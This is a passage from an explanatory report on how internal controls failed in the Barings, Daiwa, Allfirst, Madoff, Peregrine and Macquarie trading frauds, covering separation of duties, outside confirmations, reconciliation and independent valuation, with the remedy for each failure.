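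Leeson's accumulated loss was about £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million a year later. An earthquake hit Kobe, Japan, on 17 January 1995, share prices fell, and Leeson responded by buying futures on a huge scale. The loss had reached £827 million when Barings went into administration on 26 February. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts it at £927 million, including the cost of closing his positions.

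### Would separation alone have stopped him?

If someone else had run the back office, Leeson would have lost most of his methods. That person would have received the exchange's statements, and could have noticed that the prices did not match and asked who owned an account that held thousands of contracts. Leeson could not have ordered month-end entries or had statements shredded.

Barings also had time for this to work. If it had acted on the audit in August 1994, a new manager would have had at least four months to find the account before the loss could bankrupt the bank, because at the end of the year the loss was still smaller than the group's recorded capital of about £350 million. Even February may not have been too late. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that at one point early that month Leeson had won back everything he had lost since New Year. Most of the final loss came in the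 last two weeks.

The new manager would have needed real authority. Leeson dominated the Singapore staff, and brokers who carried out large trades for account 88888 said they had merely followed his instructions. A nominal head of settlements who still reported to him would probably have followed them too.

The strongest evidence against relying on separation alone is that treasury and settlements staff in London sent the money Leeson requested, even though they were already separate from him, had never worked for him and could see that his requests looked wrong.

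The High Court in London also gave the dual role less weight than the Board had. In 2003 it ruled on a claim by the Singapore company against Deloitte & Touche, which had audited its accounts for 1992 and 1993. Maitland Chambers reports that the judge found that small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both the front and back office, and that this only minimally raised the risk of unauthorised trading. He held that by the end of April 1994 the auditors' negligence was no longer an operative cause of the losses, partly because Barings' London office was enabling the fraud by sending dollars.

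The finding about risk concerns what an auditor should have suspected beforehand. If many brokers combined the jobs and few had a rogue trader, the combination was poor evidence that a given broker had one. But a trader who wanted to hide losses could still have needed it. The judge also faulted the company for not supervising how Leeson ran settlements. He found that reasonable diligence by its part-time finance director would have prevented or exposed the fraud.

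Singapore's inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, thought that until February 1995 Barings could probably still have avoided collapse, chiefly by investigating the funding requests that Leeson had been making since June 1994. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that they considered knowledge of account 88888 "hardly crucial", because any investigation would have led to it. Managers found the account within hours of Leeson's disappearance. The inspectors also found that Barings' securities company had received daily details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

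Separating trading from settlement would have made Leeson's fraud much harder, but would not necessarily have stopped it on its own. A proper check on funding would probably have exposed him even while he held both jobs. An English court that disqualified three Barings directors treated the lack of separation and the lack of funding checks as distinct failures. *Directors' Duties*, a university case study of the judgment, lists Leeson's control of both offices, the lack of any objective assessment of his unusual profits, and the unchallenged requests for funds.

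### Iguchi and the custody account at Daiwa

Iguchi never had to ask head office for money. He had handled back-office paperwork for government bonds at Daiwa's New York branch for eight years before the branch made him a trader in 1984. Because the office was small, he kept doing the books, according to Time's *A Blown Billion*. He soon lost an estimated $200,000 and hid the loss.

In October 1995 the Federal Reserve (1995) published charges against Daiwa that rested largely on Iguchi's written confession. By his account, he ran both US Treasury bond trading and the custody department, which looked after bonds for the branch and its customers. He could also influence the back-office staff who recorded his trades. The Spokesman-Review reported that he pleaded guilty that month to hiding the losses.

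The branch kept many of its bonds in an account at another bank, Bankers Trust. When Iguchi lost money, he sold bonds from that account and used the proceeds to cover the loss. Suppose a customer had left $10 million of Treasury bonds with Daiwa, and Iguchi lost $10 million. He could sell the customer's bonds, pay what he owed and leave the bonds listed in Daiwa's records. As long as the interest kept arriving, the customer would have no reason to notice. If the customer asked for the bonds back, Iguchi could hand over identical ones belonging to somebody else.

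Daiwa now owed customers bonds it no longer had, and Bankers Trust's records would show the shortage. Iguchi therefore had to falsify the branch's custody records and lie to auditors and bank examiners. Anyone who obtained the balance from Bankers Trust rather than through Iguchi would have discovered the shortage.

Iguchi kept this up for about eleven years and lost about $1.1 billion, while Leeson's fraud lasted less than three years. One likely reason is that Leeson's losses led to margin calls and ever larger requests to London for money, whereas Iguchi could sell other people's bonds. Taking away Iguchi's control of custody would have done more than taking away his bookkeeping, because it would have cut off his source of money as well as one way of hiding the loss.

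Regulators asked Daiwa to divide Iguchi's duties. The Federal Reserve and New York's banking department criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. Iguchi and other officials led them to believe that he had stopped running both trading and custody in November 1993. Helfer testified that senior managers at the branch told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated the two functions, while continuing to operate without the separation. Time reported that Daiwa split trading from record-keeping in 1993 and that this made it harder for Iguchi to use the bond accounts, but the Federal Reserve alleged in its charges that the reporting lines did not change and that he kept control of custody and some of the trading.

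A supervisor who receives such a notice could ask the bank that holds the bonds for a list of the employees who can still order them out of the custody account. The Los Angeles Times' *BANKING & FINANCE* (1995) reported that Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told the Senate that the examiners had ordered Daiwa to end Iguchi's dual role but had not focused on whether it might be hiding the misuse of customers' money.

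Iguchi eventually exposed himself by writing a confession to Daiwa's president. The bank's senior managers knew of the losses by 24 July 1995 but ordered staff to conceal them from US authorities and to continue transactions that hid them. They reported the losses to the Federal Reserve on 18 September.

In a similar earlier case, Daiwa's separate US subsidiary, Daiwa Trust, lost about $97 million in trading between 1984 and 1987, and senior managers helped to hide the loss through offshore companies. Examiners visited Daiwa Trust ten times between 1984 and 1994 without finding the loss, although they criticised its controls every time, including its failure to make staff take two-week holidays.

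The regulators' first order against Daiwa, in October 1995, required outsiders to do some of the bank's checking. An independent firm had to monitor the custody business and report to the regulators every week. New York's banking superintendent would engage accountants, at Daiwa's expense, to verify every asset the branch held for itself or its customers. A month later the regulators ordered Daiwa to close its US banking operations.

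## Confirming trades, cash and securities with outside parties

Asking Bankers Trust for a list of Daiwa's bonds would have exposed Iguchi, but perhaps not if he had posted the letter or opened the reply. Confirmation from an outside party is less reliable when the person being checked handles the request or the response.

### How a confirmation should work

Suppose a trader in Baltimore reports buying ¥1 billion from a bank in Tokyo for $8 million, with delivery in a month. A back-office clerk then has to check whether the Tokyo bank agrees. At Allfirst, according to the Grand Jury for the District of Maryland, the clerk was supposed to take the details from the computer system and confirm them with the other bank's back office.

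The clerk should first look up the Tokyo bank's contact details in a source the trader cannot alter, such as a list the back office compiled itself. The Tokyo bank then replies directly to the clerk, who compares every term, including the date. If the terms differ or no reply comes, the trade goes onto a list of unconfirmed trades for a manager outside the front office to pursue.

A bank that has made a real trade normally sends its own confirmation, so a missing confirmation is an important warning. A bank that has never heard of the trade sends nothing, and a clerk who takes silence for agreement will pass fictitious trades. Auditors face the same problem when they write to a client's bank or customers. A "positive" request asks for a reply in every case, while a "negative" one asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. If a negative request goes to the wrong address and nobody replies,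 the auditor will count the silence as agreement. Auditors can also leave the balance blank on the form so that the recipient has to look it up instead of simply signing.

A clerk who confirms trades one at a time can ask only about trades in the books. To find trades that the trader left out or deleted, the clerk has to ask the other bank for everything outstanding between the two banks. Similarly, the city clerk in Dixon found the secret account because she had asked for all the statements.

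### Paper, telephone and electronic matching

Paper confirmations leave a lasting record, but they are slow and can be forged with just a letterhead and a signature. The recipient's address is also a weak point because it often comes from the files of the person being checked.

A telephone call is quicker, and it is harder to fake if the clerk dials a number from an independent source. It leaves no record unless somebody tapes it or writes it down. A clerk in Baltimore also has to call at night to reach a Tokyo dealing room during its working hours, and people are tempted to skip inconvenient checks.

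With electronic matching, each bank enters its own version of the trade in a shared system, and software compares the two. Neither bank can edit the other's version, and an unmatched trade stays listed as unmatched until somebody deals with it. Matching a trade costs little, so a bank has less reason to exempt any. But matching works only if the other bank uses the system and traders cannot log in as back-office staff. According to The Irish Times' *Cronin was 'key weak link' in control process*, Ludwig's inquiry into Allfirst found that staff had shared passwords and that traders had too much influence over how the bank set up new trading partners in its records.

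An emailed document or a printout from a bank's website does not count as electronic matching. If it reaches the checker through the person being checked, that person can forge it as easily as a letter.

### Rusnak's paired options

The fullest account of the Allfirst fraud is the *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), by Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group. Most people call it the Ludwig report, after Eugene Ludwig, the former bank regulator who led the inquiry for Allfirst's Irish owner. His team had 30 days, could not compel anyone to talk and never interviewed Rusnak.

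Allfirst hired Rusnak in 1993. He said he made money from small differences in price between currency options and other currency contracts, but he mostly made simple bets on exchange rates using forwards. A forward is an agreement to exchange currencies on a later date at a rate fixed now. By about 1997 he had lost heavily on the yen, and he began to hide the losses with fictitious options.

The buyer of a put option on the yen pays the seller a premium for the right to sell yen at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the strike price is far above the market price, the option is "deep in the money", and the premium is large because the buyer could use it at a profit straight away.

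Rusnak typically entered two fictitious options at once. One entry might show Allfirst selling a deep-in-the-money put to a bank in Tokyo for $10 million. The other would show Allfirst buying a put with the same strike price from the same bank, also for $10 million. The premiums cancelled out, so neither bank owed the other any cash. But the option Allfirst had supposedly sold expired the same day, while the one it had supposedly bought lasted about a month.

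| | Option "sold" | Option "bought" | Effect on Allfirst's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Rusnak enters the pair | Debt of $10 million | Asset of $10 million | None |
| That evening | Expired | Asset of $10 million | A false asset of $10 million |
| About a month later | | Expires, and Rusnak enters a new pair | The false asset continues |

The false asset could hide a real loss of $10 million on his forwards. The options also made his remaining bets look hedged, which lowered the bank's estimate of his risk.

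The trades made no commercial sense. An option with a month to run should not cost the same as one that expires today, and the Tokyo bank would have had to pay $10 million for a valuable option and let it lapse unused within hours. Nobody at Allfirst noticed, because Allfirst produced no report of options that expired the day they were sold, and its software did not alert supervisors when one went unused.

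### Why the back office stopped asking

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. At first Rusnak supplied forged confirmations from brokers, but he mostly stopped in September 1998. Ludwig's team concluded that by then he had apparently persuaded the clerk responsible that the paired trades needed no confirmation because no net cash changed hands. The supposed trading partners were the Tokyo and Singapore branches of large banks, so skipping confirmation also spared the clerk from calling them in the middle of the night.

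The clerk said that staff senior to him had agreed to the exemption at a meeting in early 2000. Ludwig's team could not get anyone else to confirm this, and the practice had begun well before then.

Confirmation matters more, not less, when a pair of trades involves no net payment. When a trade requires a payment, the money provides some outside evidence, because the other bank will complain if it doesn't arrive. A pair with no net payment lacks that evidence.

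When the back office did question a trade, Rusnak sometimes produced a confirmation that did not match it. In about June 2000, he gave staff a confirmation dated the day they had asked about the trade, although he had booked it earlier. He might have made the trade only after they asked, but managers accepted the document without investigating. Ludwig's team thought such responses may have taught the clerks to see confirmation as a pointless formality.

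Rusnak also traded through prime brokerage accounts at Citibank and Bank of America. These banks settled his daily deals with other parties and combined them into forwards that Allfirst settled once a month. He entered false deals in Allfirst's records of these accounts and reversed them before the monthly settlement. The back office was supposed to confirm the net position every day but did not always do so. A trader at the French bank Société Générale later used a similar gap, cancelling fictitious trades before they were due to be confirmed.

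In 2001, after managers told him to use less of the bank's money, Rusnak raised nearly $300 million by selling five real deep-in-the-money options, which were effectively year-long loans to Allfirst. The Grand Jury for the District of Maryland lists Citibank as the first buyer, paying about $125 million in February. Rusnak then entered fictitious trades that made it look as if the bank had bought the options back, so its books omitted about $380 million of debt at the end of the year. Confirming the supposed repurchases would have exposed them. Asking each of the five buyers for a list of its open trades with Allfirst would also have exposed them, even if the clerk had never seen the false entries.

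### Exchange rates from the trader's own computer

Rusnak also influenced the exchange rates that Allfirst used to value his trades. The bank's policy required rates from a source independent of the traders. Internal auditors found in 1998 that the monthly rates did not meet this requirement, and by 2000 the bank had corrected the problem for those rates, but the correction did not cover the daily rates.

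Risk-control staff used to print the daily rates from Reuters, the financial data service, and check them by hand. In 2000 an analyst proposed a spreadsheet that would collect them automatically. Rusnak said he needed access to the rates to monitor his own risk, and suggested supplying them from one of his files. The analyst therefore built a system that sent the rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his personal computer's hard disk, and from there to a database shared by the front, middle and back offices.

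A small false change in the exchange rate could create a large false gain. Suppose he had bought ¥10 billion forward and the true rate was 120 yen to the dollar, making the yen worth $83.3 million. If the spreadsheet showed 119, the yen would appear to be worth $84.0 million. The false gain of about $700,000 would be more than three times his monthly loss limit.

In July 2000 a second analyst, from the bank's risk-assessment group, saw the danger and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." When she asked why the back office did not get its own rates, her colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate Reuters feed.

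She and her successor examined the spreadsheet after the first quarter of 2001. The cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, took their figures from his computer, bypassing Reuters. The group lowered its rating of the bank's control of market risk from "Good" to "Weak", but the back office did not start using a more secure method until October.

Nobody checked whether Rusnak had used the opportunity. The internal auditors were reassured because his rates matched independent ones when the bank fixed the problem. But traders from Allied Irish Banks later found that he had manipulated the rates and had apparently stopped in April 2001, around the time the analysts got the spreadsheet. The auditors needed to compare the old rates with Reuters' records for the same dates. Valuations can also be wrong because the outside evidence was falsified, as broker quotes were at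 the Australian bank Macquarie.

Rusnak's list of trades supposedly made after the daily cut-off was also easy to test, because a clerk could have looked for those trades in the next day's records. In one three-month period, such entries appeared on 52 of the 58 days sampled, and Rusnak sometimes left the same entry on the list for three days in a row.

### One option in a sample of 25

Internal auditors did not test any of Rusnak's confirmations in 1999. In August 2000 they sampled 25 of the treasury's transactions, but most of these were exchange-traded products, which are hard to invent. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. Allfirst had 63 currency options on its books at the time, and about half were false.

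The chance of finding at least one false option depends on the share that are false, the chance that a check exposes a false one, and the number of options sampled:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − share false × chance that a check works)^number sampled

With half of the options false and a check that always works, sampling one option gives a 50% chance of finding a false one. Sampling two gives 75%, and sampling five gives about 97%. The figures for two and five are slightly approximate because they assume the auditors could pick the same option twice. With a few more calls to Asia, the auditors would have been nearly certain to find a false option.

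A larger sample helps much less if the trader can forge the replies, and it doesn't help at all if the trader forges every one. If a check exposes a false option only one time in ten, a sample of five gives a 23% chance of discovery.

Allfirst's outside auditors met this problem a few months later. The Grand Jury charged that in January 2001 Rusnak rented a mailbox at a shop on Broadway in New York under the name David Russell. He told bank staff that Russell worked for a trading partner and could confirm one of the fictitious options to the auditors. When the bank's letter reached the mailbox, Rusnak signed the confirmation as Russell, with the title of vice-president, and sent it directly to the auditors. They received a direct reply from an outside address, as the procedure requires, but Rusnak had supplied the address.

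### How the calls exposed him

In early December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets without confirmations on the clerk's desk. The clerk said that the trades offset each other and were with Asian banks. The supervisor replied that all trades needed confirmation, and that these did not offset each other because they expired on different dates. He told the clerk to confirm them and all similar trades, though the clerk remembered only an instruction to look into the matter. The supervisor heard of no problem and assumed that the clerk had confirmed the trades.

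On 30 January 2002 the supervisor found two more unconfirmed tickets, and a search brought the total to twelve. The clerk telephoned the supposed trading partners that night. They either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

Rusnak promised to get confirmations from the broker. By the morning of 1 February he had left twelve on the clerk's desk. He had made them on his personal computer with counterfeit bank logos and kept them in a file called "fake docs". Back-office staff thought they looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak threatened to resign, then promised to supply the broker's number. He never did, and on Monday 4 February he did not come to work.

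The final loss of $691.2 million consisted of $291.6 million of false assets, $397.3 million of unrecorded debt and $2.3 million of openly recorded trading losses. Most of it had built up before the supervisor saw the first two tickets. The loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999 and $300.8 million a year later, so Allfirst might have avoided well over half of the final loss if the auditors had called a few more banks in August 2000.

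### Madoff's firm as its own custodian

Securities need confirming as well as trades, and the custodian that holds them is the natural party to ask. Bernard Madoff's customers could not get independent evidence this way because his New York firm managed their investments, acted as their custodian and issued their statements. He claimed to trade shares and options for them, but was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

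Madoff's firm had its own custodian for US shares, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of the shares that brokers hold. If Madoff had bought US shares for his customers, they should have appeared in the firm's DTC account.

After the fraud came to light, consultants made the comparison for the Inspector General of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had examined Madoff's firm several times. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) gives the result for shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. According to Madoff's trade confirmations, one investment fund, Fairfield Sentry, owned 35,682,300 of these shares. DTC's records showed 90,200 in the firm's account, most of which probably belonged to a separate business in which Madoff's firm traded shares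 with other brokers.

The consultants also compared the trades Madoff reported to two other funds with those his firm had reported to the Nasdaq market. For 14 March 2005, the funds' statements showed 1,643,600 Oracle shares bought and sold, but the firm had reported trades in only about 136,850. Investors and their auditors could not have made this comparison, because access to the trade data required special legal authority.

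A query to DTC would not have been conclusive on its own, because Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe, and a foreign custodian might have held the shares. On some days Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which Madoff could have held with other institutions in the US or abroad. But a shortage of more than 35 million shares would have forced him to say where they were, and examiners could then have asked the institution he named.

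The SEC had several chances to make such a query. H. David Kotz, its Inspector General, described them to a Senate committee (Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). In 1992, examiners wanted DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz thought there was "an excellent chance" that they would have uncovered the fraud if they had asked DTC. About a decade later, another team drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

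In 2005 a third SEC team asked Barclays for records of Madoff's trading. Barclays replied that his firm had recently opened an account, which had no transactions. The reply mentioned a relationship with a Barclays company in London, but the SEC never contacted that company. The official who received the reply did nothing with it, even though it came directly from an outside party.

During a later SEC investigation, officials asked Madoff for his DTC account number. He expected them to call DTC and thought he was finished. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that he was "astonished" when they did not follow up.

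### What the 2009 custody rule changed

In December 2009, the SEC amended its custody rule, which applies to registered investment advisers who hold clients' money or securities or have the power to withdraw them. Previously, an adviser could send clients their account statements itself if an independent accountant carried out a surprise examination of the assets each year. The amendment removed that option. Advisers must now make enquiries that give them good reason to believe the custodian sends statements directly to clients at least quarterly. Many advisers also need the annual surprise examination, but some are exempt, including those whose only power is to deduct their fees.

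Direct statements from the custodian would not have helped Madoff's customers, because the custodian was his own firm. The rule therefore requires more when an adviser or a related company holds the assets. The accountant who carries out the surprise examination must be registered with, and subject to regular inspection by, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The adviser must also obtain a yearly report on the custodian's controls. For this report, an accountant must verify that the custodian's records agree with those of an unrelated custodian, such as DTC.

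For US shares, this is the comparison the SEC's examiners failed to make. But the rule still lets advisers' affiliates hold clients' assets, so the protection depends on the accountant getting the records directly from DTC. In 1992, Madoff had shown that he was willing to supply them himself.

### Peregrine's post office box

Russell Wasendorf deceived auditors and regulators about his customers' cash for years. He owned and ran Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, that kept customers' money in a separate account at US Bank. Cash at a bank should be the easiest asset to confirm, since the bank knows the balance and has no reason to lie about it.

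In a confession quoted by FraudBytes (2012), Wasendorf wrote that he had the bank's statements delivered to him unopened. He was also the only person at the firm with online access to the account, and he told the bank to deal only with him. According to farmdoc daily (2016), he used a scanner and Photoshop to change the figures on the statements. He also replaced the bank's return address with PO Box 706 in Cedar Falls, which he rented.

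Anyone who took the bank's address from a statement would therefore write to Wasendorf. In a part of the confession reproduced by NexusFi, he explains that he typed the balance he needed on the confirmation form, forged a bank officer's signature and posted the form back.

Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, worked alone. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request, decide who should receive it and provide the envelope (CFTC (2013)). She posted the letter herself, but it still went to Wasendorf's box. She had also failed to notice that he alone controlled the customers' account. The Commission permanently barred her from practising before it.

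The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, also sent its requests to the box, according to Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*. The Association and the auditor checked separately, but both relied on an address that Wasendorf had supplied. A call to US Bank on a number from a public directory could have shown that the box did not belong to the bank.

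Wasendorf adapted when banking moved online. He wrote that he learned to falsify online statements too, and that regulators accepted them without question.

In 2012 the Association pressed Wasendorf to let it confirm the balance through Confirmation.com, a service that carries requests between auditors and banks. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* reports that he resisted before giving in. Banking Exchange's *Confirmations confirmed online confirmation thwarts fraud lowers errors* reports that the fraud came out within 24 hours of the requirement to use the service. Much of this account comes from the company that sells the service, which had an obvious interest in the story, but the regulators' records fit the timing. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July 2012 and left the confession in his car, and the Commission charged him the next day. Peregrine's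 2011 accounts had overstated its funds by more than $215 million, and the bank account held only about $5 million. A court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

The service put Wasendorf at risk of exposure because it checks banks' identities itself and sends each request to the bank, so he could no longer choose where requests were sent. It still needed his consent, so he could delay by withholding it. An auditor or regulator who is refused consent can treat the balance as unconfirmed and ask the bank another way.

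## Reconciling positions and valuing them from independent data

Peregrine's regulators needed Wasendorf's consent to confirm his balance online, but a bank that trades futures receives the exchange's records every day, whether or not the trader agrees. Staff can use these records to check that each trade in the bank's books exists, value the positions at prices the trader did not supply, and calculate the trader's daily profit to compare with the trader's own estimate.

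The London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie had all three checks in place when one of its traders, Travis Klein, recorded 426 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022. Unwinding his positions cost about $57.8 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £13 million in November 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Macquarie explains how each check failed, and the *Final Notice* (2024) to Klein, published with it, describes how he got past them.

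### An order to cut risk

Klein joined Macquarie as a graduate in 2017 and traded derivatives linked to freight rates, iron ore, steel and coal. In June 2020 he was losing money on freight, and his supervisors told him to reduce his positions and take no new risks for two weeks. He thought the freight market was too thin to reduce his positions within days, though he later accepted that he could have done it within weeks. He told the FCA that he felt he could not disappoint his supervisors, so he entered trades that made his risk look smaller, expecting the deception to last a day.

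He could do this because Macquarie's traders entered trades directly into its risk system and could later amend, backdate or cancel them. Inside the bank, his false trades looked like exchange trades, but no exchange had any record of them.

### Matching trades with the exchange's record

Every day, Macquarie's operations staff compared the trades in the risk system with those in a second system, which took its data directly from the exchanges. A trade that appears only in the exchange's data may be one the trader has hidden, and a trade that appears only in the bank's may be fictitious. British law, under *Post-trade controls*, requires firms that trade by algorithm to compare their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing members, in real time where those bodies supply real-time data.

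Whoever designs such a comparison has to decide which trades to leave out, and some omissions are sensible. If two traders agree a deal today that will reach the exchange tomorrow, including it tonight produces a meaningless break, and staff who see dozens of these every evening stop reading them. Macquarie presumably left out trades with a future clearing date (those not yet due to reach the clearing house) for this reason, but no other check covered them.

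At first Klein left his false trades open for several days and then cancelled them. They appeared as breaks, and the operations staff asked him about them. One of the staff had already suggested, on 16 June 2020, that he could avoid breaks by entering a future clearing date when he knew a trade would reach the exchange late. From late July he did this with trades that would never reach it, and he kept postponing the date. He used the early method for 22 trades and the later one for 420, with 16 counted under both.

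The earlier purchase of 100 index futures shows why this worked. Suppose the trader's manager orders him to sell the contracts, and he enters a false sale of 100 with tomorrow's clearing date. The purchase matches the exchange's record and the software skips the sale, so the report shows no breaks. The bank's risk system shows a position of zero, while the exchange's record still shows 100 contracts. The next day he postpones the clearing date and gets another clean report.

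One remedy is to count a trade's age from its original entry date, regardless of its current clearing date. Any trade with no exchange record after, say, three days then goes on the list of breaks. Another is to compare total positions as well as individual trades. Here the totals differ by 100 contracts, all from one sale awaiting clearing, so a clerk can ask the broker whether that sale exists.

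Cash payments can also expose false positions. If a bank's books falsely show that it has sold 100 contracts, the clearing house will keep demanding margin on them. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommended in *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008) comparing traders' positions with their margin calls. It also listed settlement outside the normal cycle as a warning sign, and delayed settlement dates recur in other trading frauds.

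The design must also settle who explains a break and when staff escalate it. Macquarie's operations staff asked the trader first, then decided for themselves whether to escalate. In July 2020 they noticed that several of Klein's trades had sat for days without a matching exchange entry. They discussed this with one of his supervisors and with the division's chief operating officer's team, but nobody followed it through. By 11 November 2021 at least one of them knew that Klein was giving trades future clearing dates, and he continued for another three months.

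A fixed timetable for escalating breaks would have left less to staff judgement. For example, a break could go to an operations manager after one day, to the trader's supervisor after two, and to someone outside the trading division after three. A clerk then doesn't have to decide whether a friendly colleague deserves more time. Macquarie had time limits for resolving breaks, but staff did not always keep to them, so it helps if software escalates breaks automatically.

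### Two figures for the day's profit

At the end of each day, Klein sent an estimate of his profit or loss to Macquarie's product control team, which compared it with its own figure. Comparing the two figures is a good way to find mistakes. If a trader thinks he made $30,000 and the team's figure is $3 million, somebody has probably mistyped a price or a quantity.

The check is weaker against deceit, because both figures at Macquarie came from trades in the same risk system, including Klein's false ones. The team was most likely to notice the false trades through backdated entries, which changed the profit on trades after the day they were supposedly made.

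The team had to ask for an explanation only if backdated trades changed the profit by more than $50,000. This limit applied to the net change, after gains were offset against losses. On 3 June 2020, two weeks before his first fictitious trade, Klein asked the team what the limit was, and they told him.

Suppose a trader wants to replace an old fictitious trade with a new one that shows a slightly larger profit. He makes two backdated entries on the same day:

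| Entry | Effect on recorded profit |
|---|---|
| Cancels the old fictitious trade | −$560,000 |
| Enters the new one at a better price | +$600,000 |
| Net change | +$40,000 |
| Gross change, ignoring the signs | $1,160,000 |

The net change is under $50,000, so nobody has to ask about it. If the trader does the same on 20 working days, he adds $800,000 of false profit without anyone having to question it. Adding an offsetting trade reduces the net change but always increases the gross change, so a $50,000 limit on the gross change would catch him on the first day, when the total is more than 23 times the limit.

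The drawback is that honest corrections look much the same. A trader who entered a real trade at the wrong price also has to cancel and re-enter it, which might produce exactly these two figures. A bank could keep the $50,000 net limit and add a higher gross limit, such as $500,000, which would still catch the example. It could also add up each trader's small discrepancies over a month, since honest errors should tend to offset each other.

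FINRA advised firms to limit what traders know about the details of their monitoring. That is sensible, but a threshold is hard to keep secret. A trader who gets no questions about $45,000 and always gets one about $55,000 will work it out. Random checks below the limit are harder to avoid. Suppose staff examine one day in 20 at random, and an examination always exposes a false entry. A trader who makes one every day for 60 working days has this chance of being caught:

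1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = about 95%

Klein sometimes exceeded the limit, and when he did, he often persuaded the team to make an adjustment. On 1 September 2021 he discussed a difference of $700,000 with them and asked them to send the email only to him. On 23 November he cancelled several fictitious trades and entered 23 new ones, which produced more than $50 million of backdated entries. He asked the team to leave $579,000 out of the day's figures, claiming he had entered a wrong price, and blamed the backdated entries on an error in a close-out date. After the adjustment, his profit estimate of $272,000 matched the team's figure.

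He usually arranged adjustments in private chats, often with junior staff, who sometimes then emailed the rest of the team to confirm them. A stricter threshold would have led to more questions, but the team was already accepting his answers to the ones it asked. Macquarie could have required a senior member of product control to read the original messages and approve any adjustment above a set amount.

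### Prices the trader did not supply

Options are harder to value independently than futures because their price depends on volatility, an estimate of how much the market will move before the option expires. Brokers supply these estimates as a curve, with a figure for each future period. For an option whose strike price is close to the market price, a common approximation is:

option value ≈ 0.4 × market price × yearly volatility × √(years to expiry)

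Suppose iron ore costs $100 a tonne and a trader owns one-year options on 500,000 tonnes. At a volatility of 30%, the options are worth about $12 a tonne. If the trader changes the broker's volatility figure to 35%, they appear to be worth $14 a tonne, and he gains $1 million on paper. Every trade in the books is real, so comparing the trades with the exchange's record would not reveal the change.

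The Basel Committee's *Prudent valuation guidance* (2019) lets dealers value their own positions from day to day, but calls for a unit independent of the dealing room to verify the prices at least monthly. That unit can use exchange prices, prices on market screens, or quotes from several independent brokers. If only one broker will quote a price, the Committee suggests caution, such as adjusting the valuation.

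Macquarie similarly required its valuation team to get quotes independently or test the ones that traders supplied. Some members neither tested Klein's quotes nor got their own. He gave the team 73 quotes from three brokers between June 2020 and January 2022, and the FCA found that he had falsified at least 46 (63%). He altered the figures, and sometimes he also changed a quote's date or deleted whole months from it. The team was in a similar position to the Allfirst staff who valued trades with exchange rates from Rusnak's own computer.

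The false quotes were easy to expose, because each broker knew what it had sent. If the valuation team had picked three of the 73 quotes at random and asked the brokers to resend them, it would have had about a 95% chance of picking at least one false quote. The team would have had to write to the brokers itself, since Klein could have altered the second copy too.

When Macquarie closed Klein's positions, differences between some recorded values and market prices cost it $1.3 million. That is small compared with the total loss, which suggests that Klein concealed most of the loss with fictitious trades.

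A valuation check needs a threshold too, because honest brokers disagree. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) recommends objective thresholds for when to challenge a valuation that differs from outside prices. Setting these in money as well as in percentages is safer. In the iron ore example, a difference of two percentage points in volatility may look like ordinary disagreement between brokers, but it changes the value of the position by $400,000. The Federal Reserve tells banks to log the reason for each discrepancy and its effect on profit, and to report significant ones to senior management. It lists relying too much on traders' input as a common weakness in valuation.

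### One check excused because of another

Because traders could edit their own records, Macquarie added a compensating control, a weekly report of cancelled, amended and backdated entries. Each time Klein moved a clearing date, the system recorded an amendment. Between June 2020 and December 2021 he was responsible for 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 entries in these categories, or 70%, and averaged more than 20 every working day. His count includes changes to genuine trades, but the FCA still found that he stood out clearly from the desk's other traders.

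His supervisors did not see this concentration. They received a spreadsheet with thousands of lines, too many to read, so they relied on a summary table in the covering email. The table separated entries that a rule or the risk staff had already explained from those that a senior member of staff still had to explain. It did not show whether one trader was making most of the entries.

Until May 2021, the summary left out futures cleared through an exchange. After that, the spreadsheet included them, but a rule automatically marked them as explained, so the summary never highlighted them. Macquarie exempted these trades because it believed the daily comparison with the exchange's records covered them.

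If a trader changed the price of an ordinary trade, the trade no longer matched the exchange's record and a break appeared that evening. But the comparison skipped trades with future clearing dates, so when Klein moved a trade's clearing date into the future, the comparison no longer covered it. The weekly report still excused the change because the comparison was supposed to catch false amendments.

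Suppose each of two checks catches 90% of false trades. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of false trades get past both. If the second check skips everything the first is supposed to cover, 10% get through, the same as with the first check alone.

Before excusing trades from one check, a bank can list them and confirm that each one went through the other check. On most evenings after July 2020, Klein's false trades would have been on Macquarie's list of excused trades but missing from the comparison with the exchange. In November 2020, the committee in charge of the weekly report still had unanswered questions about whether the comparison worked well enough, but it provisionally approved the rules that depended on it. The committee was supposed to meet every quarter but did not do so regularly.

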